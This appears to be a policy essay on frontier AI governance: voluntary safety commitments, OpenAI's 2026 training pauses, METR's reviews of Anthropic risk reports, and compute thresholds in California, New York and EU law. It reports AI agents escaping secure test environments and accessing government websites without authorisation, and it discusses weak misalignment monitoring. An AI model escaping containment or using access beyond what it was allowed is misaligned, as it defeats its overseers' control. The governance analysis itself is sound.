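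OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

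The dates suggest that the written threshold didn't trigger the pause. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but on 18 August it described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by about 4 August. Earlier evidence about Astra may have contributed to the pause, but so did the incident, after which OpenAI immediately restricted any research runs that could execute code or reach the internet.

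The threshold did matter afterwards. Once OpenAI decided Astra might be Critical, it required its strictest security for work with the model and monitored every use of it with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new standard. To its credit, OpenAI acted on a possible crossing without waiting for a definite one. But it also said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, so its leaders evidently didn't think following the written rules would be enough.

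Pressure from inside OpenAI may have helped. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and linked it to the concerns of OpenAI's researchers.

The first round of improvements soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents got out of a secure test environment again in September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition outsiders couldn't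 check.

During this second pause, OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The second pause was clearly a fresh judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But OpenAI was still working on the framework that would require them. By the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had introduced safety cases, cut frontier training off from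 the live internet, and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic also slowed some of its reinforcement learning. The company did this months after dropping its promise to stop unilaterally, so companies can decide to pause without a rule that forces them to. But these decisions all followed incidents, some of them very public, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to make a company act before an incident.

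### Who checks whether a company has kept its word?

METR has probably examined Anthropic's claims more closely than any other outside group. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's report didn't adequately support that claim.

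In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

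This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything. For its later work on automated research, METR saw far more private data but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That's a reasonable concern given worries about a race, but it means the public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

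Some critics doubt that METR could do the job in any case. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give embedded outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at the AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Gyges points out that financial auditors would have to step aside over some of these ties. METR discloses the ties, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence. But Gyges seems right about power, since METR can't make Anthropic do anything.

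Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues that companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Even an auditor with full access and legal powers would face these problems.

Companies can even fail to notice whether a particular safeguard is switched on, which should be much easier to check. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the assessment of chemical and biological weapons, the risk for which the company had built its ASL-3 protections.

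### How companies score on their voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded sixteen companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and looked for public evidence that the company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

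The study measures what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor security. But public statements don't establish how secure a company is either. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its commitments for a summit in Paris, described strict access controls, penetration testing and a bug bounty programme, but readers can't tell from this whether a determined government could steal its models.

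*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve policies that companies had published under the 2024 Seoul commitments. On 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the policies had a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a clear capability threshold for pausing development. The study assessed the quality of the commitments, not whether companies kept them, but a commitment to pause is hard to break if it doesn't specify when the company would pause.

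### Why some commitments held

The cost of the safeguards seems to explain more of this record than the clarity of the tests. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it was still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI tightened its controls when it was only possible that Astra was Critical. Neither step was prohibitively expensive. Anthropic called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

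Clear tests matter more when the next step is expensive or when a company has to persuade others. A vague threshold can lead a willing company to install a filter, but it probably won't persuade a competitor to stop training. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty about biological risk left it with a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act.

Outside checks have so far done more to inform people than to change what companies do. After METR criticized the February report, Anthropic published a more cautious one in August that raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The models had also become more capable in the meantime, so the criticism may not explain the change. State laws that make companies publish and follow their frameworks may give such criticism more force.

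Competition affected Anthropic's promise before any rival had forced the company to choose between pausing and keeping up. OpenAI paused twice without a binding agreement that its competitors would do the same. But apart from the large training run that stayed on hold, each pause lasted two weeks or less, and a leading company can stop for two weeks without losing its place. If a required safeguard took a year to build, keeping the promise would set a company back far more, and no frontier developer has yet accepted a setback of that size.

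## Can a law on frontier AI keep up with the technology?

A law can bind a company more firmly than its own policy can, because executives can't rewrite a statute when it becomes expensive to follow. But legislators have to define in advance which AI systems the law covers, and that definition can quickly go out of date. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. By December, Anthropic had disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used too little computing power to count as frontier models under the law.

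California's legislators are already trying to fix this. How well a law keeps up may therefore depend less on its original text than on how soon someone can correct it and whether the changes strengthen or weaken it.

### How a rule loses its target

Misspecification usually starts when lawmakers make a reasonable choice of something measurable to stand for the harm they fear. The measure works well enough at first, but then the technology changes, and the rule starts to miss things it should cover or to cover things it shouldn't. LawAI, a research institute that works on law and AI, collects several such cases in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

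The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is one of the clearest examples of a law that failed to keep up with technology. To settle a dispute over home taping, Congress let consumers copy music and added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. It expected digital audio tape to become the normal household format, so the Act set out detailed rules for devices that copy "digital musical recordings" and excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive from that term. Few households bought the tape machines. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a hard drive, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover it. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could avoid the Act by passing music through a computer first.

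Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, in the first US law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The mistake was easy to notice because a rule that covers too much gives people a reason to complain. A safety law that covers too little can keep failing unnoticed, since the companies it misses have no reason to object.

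The closest precedent for today's AI laws is a set of US export controls from the 1990s, meant to stop rival states from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers improved so fast that officials raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original figure. By then anyone could get around the limit by buying many ordinary computers and linking them into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

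### What the computing thresholds miss

Legislators understandably chose computing power again for AI, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. The laws measure it in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Main threshold | How it treats later training |
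|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations | Counts fine-tuning, and also the computing power spent on making synthetic training data |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Separately covers a model distilled from a frontier model, if that costs more than $5 million |
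| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Separately covers large and expensive fine-tuning of a covered model |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

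Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His figure can be compared with SB 53's threshold only if it includes later training, which the law counts. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the figure does include reinforcement learning and other work after the first stage of training.

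SB 53 leaves some doubt about how much computing power counts toward a model's total. Its definition, which appears on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, adds the computing power used in the original training run to what the developer uses for later changes to the model. If several Claude versions build on one earlier model, the legal total for each depends on whether Anthropic counted that shared training every time. The definition also doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could train a small model on text generated by a much larger one without counting the larger model's computing power.

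On the most natural reading, though, SB 53 doesn't treat most of the Claude models of 2026 as frontier models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover them, but we can't be sure from Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" than 10^26. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. The RAISE Act, as first passed, would not have covered the models that SB 53 leaves out unless Anthropic had distilled them from larger models.

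SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. According to National Law Review, the law covers any developer that has trained a frontier model or started to. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion as backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, the company would still have to publish a safety framework, but it would need transparency reports only for models above that threshold. The law wouldn't apply to a newcomer that matched the smaller Claude models without ever training a model above the threshold.

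Nesov's guesses also show how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and better training methods have since made each operation about three times as productive. Another developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations. The law could easily miss this model, even though it would be as dangerous as the first one, which the law would cover.

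The threshold still has some use. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, well above California's threshold. But about half of the notable models in its database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Critics of SB 1047 had mostly worried that 10^26 would soon cover far too many models as computing power got cheaper, but at least in Anthropic's case, the threshold became too narrow first.

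SB 1047 added a $100 million test meant to answer those critics. The test kept cheap models out but made the other problem worse. The bill covered only models that met both tests, so once the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, a model could cross the computing threshold and still not be covered.

### Capabilities that come from outside training

In the same month that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Such a model produces better results when a user gives it more time to reason, without further training. Developers also gain a lot from scaffolding, the software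 that lets a model use tools or work with other models. A threshold based on training doesn't account for either gain.

Even the amount of training is hard to define. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, it is unclear whether its training ever finishes. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to build a successor below the threshold. A legislature could decide to cover the successor too, but it would then have to say how much of the discovery must come from the covered model, and whether the successor's own successors are also covered. Different states could reasonably give different answers, and companies would have an incentive to plan around them.

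Legislators could lower the computing threshold. A California bill from December 2026, AB 1, would set it at 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of that decline. That may be worth doing, but the legislature would soon have to lower the threshold again.

### Who should be able to move the line?

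Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Early drafts of SB 53 gave the state's Attorney General a similar power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final law only lets the Department of Technology recommend that the legislature make changes.

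An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the law's inability to update itself among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a developer takes on the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. So they had considered a law that could update itself and gave it up in a political bargain.

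The department has to report by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on computing power lets developers tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models had typically been too high. The department had stopped accepting public comments for its first report six months before that disclosure, on 1 June 2026. It can still consider the new figures, but even a yearly review can easily miss the year's most important evidence.

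An agency with power to make rules can move faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by selling slightly modified versions there. In October 2023 the department extended the controls to the modified chips and, according to LawAI, waived the usual waiting period so that the change took effect in less than a week. The Commerce Secretary promised to control any chip redesigned to get around the rules "the very next day." Extending the controls to Nvidia's modified chips had taken a year, most of it before the department issued the new rule.

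The EU AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This seems better than California's arrangement because an update can go ahead when legislators are busy or deadlocked, but they can still stop one they dislike.

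### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by regulating companies rather than models. Their law would apply to any business that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, whatever kind of model it builds. Regulators already treat banks and insurers in much the same way, because financial products change too quickly for a law to list them. The approach would also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or leaks a secret training method.

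Basing a law's scope on company spending suits frontier AI fairly well. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier, and accountants can check a company's spending more easily than engineers can agree on what counts as training. A company that found a more efficient algorithm would also still be covered unless it cut its spending.

SB 53 relies only partly on company size. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not cover a rich developer whose models all stay below that computing threshold, and a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet to sell avoids the heaviest duties. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that drops the computing threshold. It would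 apply to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year, if they also put $5 million or more into one model.

Spending is still only a proxy for risk, and it will fail if dangerous models become cheap to build. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. A company-based law is probably the best available way to cover the developers who first reach a given capability, but it does much less about those who reach it two years later on a small budget.

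### Letting companies choose the safeguards

A law also has to specify what covered companies must do. SB 53 is deliberately vague about this and, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes, prescribes no particular standards. A large developer must publish a framework explaining whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then follow it. Because the law doesn't name specific tests or safeguards, better ones can't make it obsolete.

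The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of US antitrust law, shows how durable a broadly worded law can be. It outlaws combinations in restraint of trade, and for well over a century courts have applied it to businesses that Congress couldn't have imagined in 1890. But judges had many cases to learn from, and regulators of frontier AI may see few before a very serious one occurs.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and justifies the change. Anthropic's move away from its promise to pause would apparently be lawful under such a rule if the company explained it. The law mainly stops a company from claiming to follow one policy while following another. This is useful because outside reviewers can then point to a legal duty, but it doesn't guarantee any level of safety.

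In November 2026, a state report proposed going further. Under its proposals, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had escaped their test environments.

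California has revisited its approach about once a year since 2024, which is fast for a legislature. But the strictest proposals came only after the incidents they might have helped prevent.

### Expiry dates, reviews and the Montreal Protocol

A review clause requires someone to check whether a law still works, while a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. LawAI recommends frequent reviews, though it concedes that US agencies often treat existing review requirements as a formality. It also recommends stating the law's purpose in the text so that courts can interpret an outdated term sensibly.

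Sunset clauses force a legislature to decide whether to renew a law, but if it deadlocks, the law expires. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse this way in 2004, ten years after passing it. Sunset clauses can also limit laws that stop others from regulating. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Whoever drafts a sunset clause should therefore consider whether an outdated rule would be worse than no rule, which is probably true of a minor reporting duty but probably not of a safeguard against catastrophe.

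Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, existing limits stayed in force unless countries agreed to change them. Countries first agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying ozone, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries.

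The treaty made its limits unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Countries then try to reach consensus on stricter limits for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, with safeguards for both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member about six months later, including those that voted against them, and no national parliament has to ratify them. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members thus agreed in advance to let the limits change quickly, but kept more control over which chemicals the treaty covers.

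Frontier AI lacks several things that made this work. A tonne of CFCs does roughly the same damage whoever releases it, so negotiators could limit the cause of the harm almost directly. Computing power is a much less reliable indicator of harm, and lowering the threshold may mostly add harmless models. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made each new limit easier to accept, but frontier models have no comparable substitute. Expert assessments every four years were frequent enough for the ozone layer, whereas Anthropic's models outgrew California's definition in less than a year.

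A law on frontier AI could separate numbers from scope in the same way. A legislature could decide which kinds of company and danger the law covers, and let an agency tighten the numerical thresholds after each expert review.

### Testing frontier models like aircraft

In June 2026 Amodei proposed moving from transparency laws to rules closer to those the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to aircraft. In 2025 he had supported only transparency laws, because he thought detailed rules written too early would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. By mid-2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to test for.

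Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. California has since begun to build a system of the private kind, with newly signed laws on independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

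This design could last longer than a list of safeguards, because testers can change their methods while the legal duty stays the same. It would also include the power to block a release, which METR's reviews of Anthropic lack. But Amodei's plan uses computing power to decide which models need testing, and six months later a disclosure from Anthropic, his own company, showed how many capable models a threshold like California's would miss. A trigger based on the company would suit the plan better.

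A check before release would also come too late for some of the dangers Amodei lists. The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests, before any release. His proposal includes security standards and prompt reporting of incidents, which would help, but California's idea of testing throughout development is better suited to that kind of incident.

Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of crash investigations to know what makes an aircraft safe, and they can test a wing until it breaks. As Cotra pointed out, there is no settled test for loss of control. Until there is one, an AI regulator would block or approve models largely on judgement, so it matters more who holds that power.

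### The power to update is also the power to weaken

Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to his four risks and to protect it against political favouritism. That worry is reasonable, given that the US government had restricted and released particular companies' models that summer with few published rules. The power to add dangerous models to a list quickly could also let an official remove an ally's model just as fast.

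Rules that are easy to change have often become looser. Each of the six changes to the supercomputer threshold raised it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office because Congress had never passed it as a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That was a fair reason, and the proposal didn't change the start date for rules on general-purpose models, but it also shows that a regulator can delay its own law by not having the details ready on time.

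Delegation also makes rule-making less accountable to voters. They can remove legislators who write a bad rule, but few will ever hear of the official who revises it. Companies will know who that official is, and they can afford to take part in every technical consultation. Legislators can also pass a vague law, take credit for acting, and leave the hard choices to unelected officials.

Still, leaving the definition to the legislature doesn't keep a law as strong as it was when it passed. As training becomes more efficient, SB 53 covers fewer of the models it was meant for, so it weakens without anyone voting to weaken it. An agency's decision to raise a threshold would at least be public and open to challenge.

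One way to limit the danger is to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. An agency could extend a safety rule by itself but need the legislature's consent to relax it, much as the Montreal Protocol made stricter limits easy to adopt. This works only if stricter rules are reliably safer. They almost always were for CFCs, but the safety filters that hindered Hugging Face's staff during the July attack give reason to doubt that the same is true for AI. Requiring the legislature's consent would make such a mistake hard to undo.

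## Would restrictive rules entrench the status quo?

Some restrictive rules do entrench the status quo. Laws that put the same burden on firms of every size have tended to favour large ones, and some supposedly conditional bans have lasted for decades. But the heaviest duties in state laws on frontier AI fall on a handful of very large developers, so this evidence applies only partly to those laws. Leaving AI unregulated can also protect the companies that are already ahead, and a law that prevents regulation can be as hard to undo as a regulation.

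### The accelerationist case

Much of the case is older than the current AI boom. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) starts by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new, which he calls the permission question. He thinks the default should be "innovation allowed", and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Society can deal with other problems as they appear, he argues, mostly through existing law, education and social pressure.

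His best argument is that restrictive rules can prevent benefits that nobody can see. Commercial use of the internet was illegal until 1989, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students not to send email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor. The officials responsible probably meant well but couldn't imagine online shops or search engines. Nobody could have measured the ban's harm at the time, because the things it prevented didn't exist yet. Thierer argues similarly about transport. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all dangerous early on and became safer through trial and error.

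The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in a 2023 manifesto. He described markets and innovation as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end (Fortune, 2023). He also wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been suppressed "a form of murder" (quoted in 404 Media). His firm invests in AI companies, so a slowdown would cost him money, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

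In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson explains why laws written early in a technology's life might go wrong. Legislators can't know enough about a changing industry, and its largest companies have the most reason to organise and influence legislators. This can lead to regulatory capture, where an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. Procedural requirements then make the rules slow to revise. Dickinson would rather let judges apply general laws on fraud, contracts and negligence.

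One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In August 2026 he warned that models would wait in long queues for approval from a federal AI regulator, which he said would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences.

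When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves. In a post quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or that they needed an approval process that would replace product liability. He argued that they already had good commercial reasons for caution, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits.

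Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe will soon rely more on liability too. From 9 December, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

These writers make several separate claims, and each has a different "status quo" in mind.

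| Claim | What the rule would keep in place |
|---|---|
| Large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily | Market shares |
| Incumbents help write the rules | Market shares and political influence |
| Temporary restrictions become permanent | The law |
| Banned experiments hide benefits nobody can foresee | Today's technology |
| Delay costs lives | Today's medicine |
| Approval powers put a few people in charge | The distribution of power |

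A rule can do one of these things without the others. For example, a cap on all developers might protect no company's market share but still stay in force long after it was needed.

### The dynamist objection to central control

Someone can accept the last claim in the table without wanting AI to arrive quickly. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the writer Virginia Postrel contrasted "dynamists", who want many people to shape the future by experimenting, with "stasists", who want either to preserve the past or to have experts manage change. By that definition, a single government project to build advanced AI as fast as possible would be stasist.

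Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses Postrel's distinction between dynamism and stasis to criticise some of the safety camp's ideas in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). In another version of the essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, she classes surveillance, licensing and limits on the number of AI projects as stasist. She wants ways to handle the risks that leave room for decentralised experiments, and she favours building technologies that help people manage the dangers of other technologies. But she makes an exception for some precautionary friction before a developer openly releases a frontier model.

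Dynamists accept some kinds of rules. Postrel wanted simple, general rules that protect criticism and competition, and she wanted people to be able to make lasting, enforceable commitments. A safety promise that outsiders can enforce would fit her idea quite well, but a board that decides which three companies may train large models would conflict with it.

Toner's objection is harder for the safety camp to dismiss than Andreessen's because she takes the danger from AI seriously. Its weakness is that people can learn from a failed experiment only if they survive it. Decentralisation keeps most mistakes small and local, but it doesn't help if one developer's mistake can harm everyone.

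### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The best recent evidence that technology rules hurt small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and applies to firms of almost any size.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Losing an app that nobody uses does little harm. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer people build them, some that would have succeeded never appear.

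The economists then modelled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They estimated that in the long run the law reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third. Few other studies have put a number on the unseen losses that Thierer describes. The estimate is uncertain because almost any app might have European users, so it is hard to find apps that the law didn't affect. It also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained.

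*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside firms that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, largely because firms owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

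The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. GDPR therefore supports the claim that compliance costs favour large firms, but it is only weak evidence that the advantage is permanent.

### Did regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that safety rules supposedly ruined. In 1990 the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Regulators kept adding requirements during the 1970s, often for plants already under construction. Crews had to redo finished work, and owners paid interest on their loans during the delays.

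Later research attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down US costs over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that rise. This doesn't settle the dispute, because some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation.

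Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 nuclear reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea. South Korea also regulates nuclear safety, but it built similar designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the figures excluded interest during construction, which adds up when projects run late.

The nuclear evidence counts against unstable rules at least as much as strict ones. Cohen complained mainly that requirements changed after builders had started work. Adaptive governance could cause the same problem if a regulator revised its demands halfway through an expensive training run. Developers can usually change software more easily than builders can move pipes, but they would still benefit from knowing which new rules apply to work already under way.

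### Do these cases carry over to frontier AI?

GDPR applied to small app developers with no legal department, but SB 53 exempts small developers from its heaviest duties, so those duties can't drive start-ups out of business in the same way. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply to the charge of capture. Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

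SB 53's history partly supports him. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back the bill. If the law mainly protected incumbents, the other large developers should have wanted it too. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so complying was easier for it than it would be for a rival starting from nothing.

An exemption also ends when a small company becomes a serious competitor. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That adds 5% to a challenger's $100 million training run, but only 0.5% to a leader's $1 billion run. Neither amount is likely to stop a company that can raise so much money. A long wait for approval could do more damage, as could a rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model. Open-weight developers of any size can't comply with that rule, because other people hold the copies.

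The effect on market shares also depends on the type of restriction. Issuing only a few licences would keep newcomers out, and banning all new training would preserve the current ranking. A capability limit on all companies would let weaker ones catch up while the leaders waited. Sacks's warning about cartels is most convincing if the leading companies choose the limit themselves, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may also be agreeing to compete less.

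### Why some temporary restrictions last

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. The government had still not done so by 2025, and the ban remained in force. The law resembles an if-then commitment in reverse, because the restriction came first and a trigger was supposed to end it.

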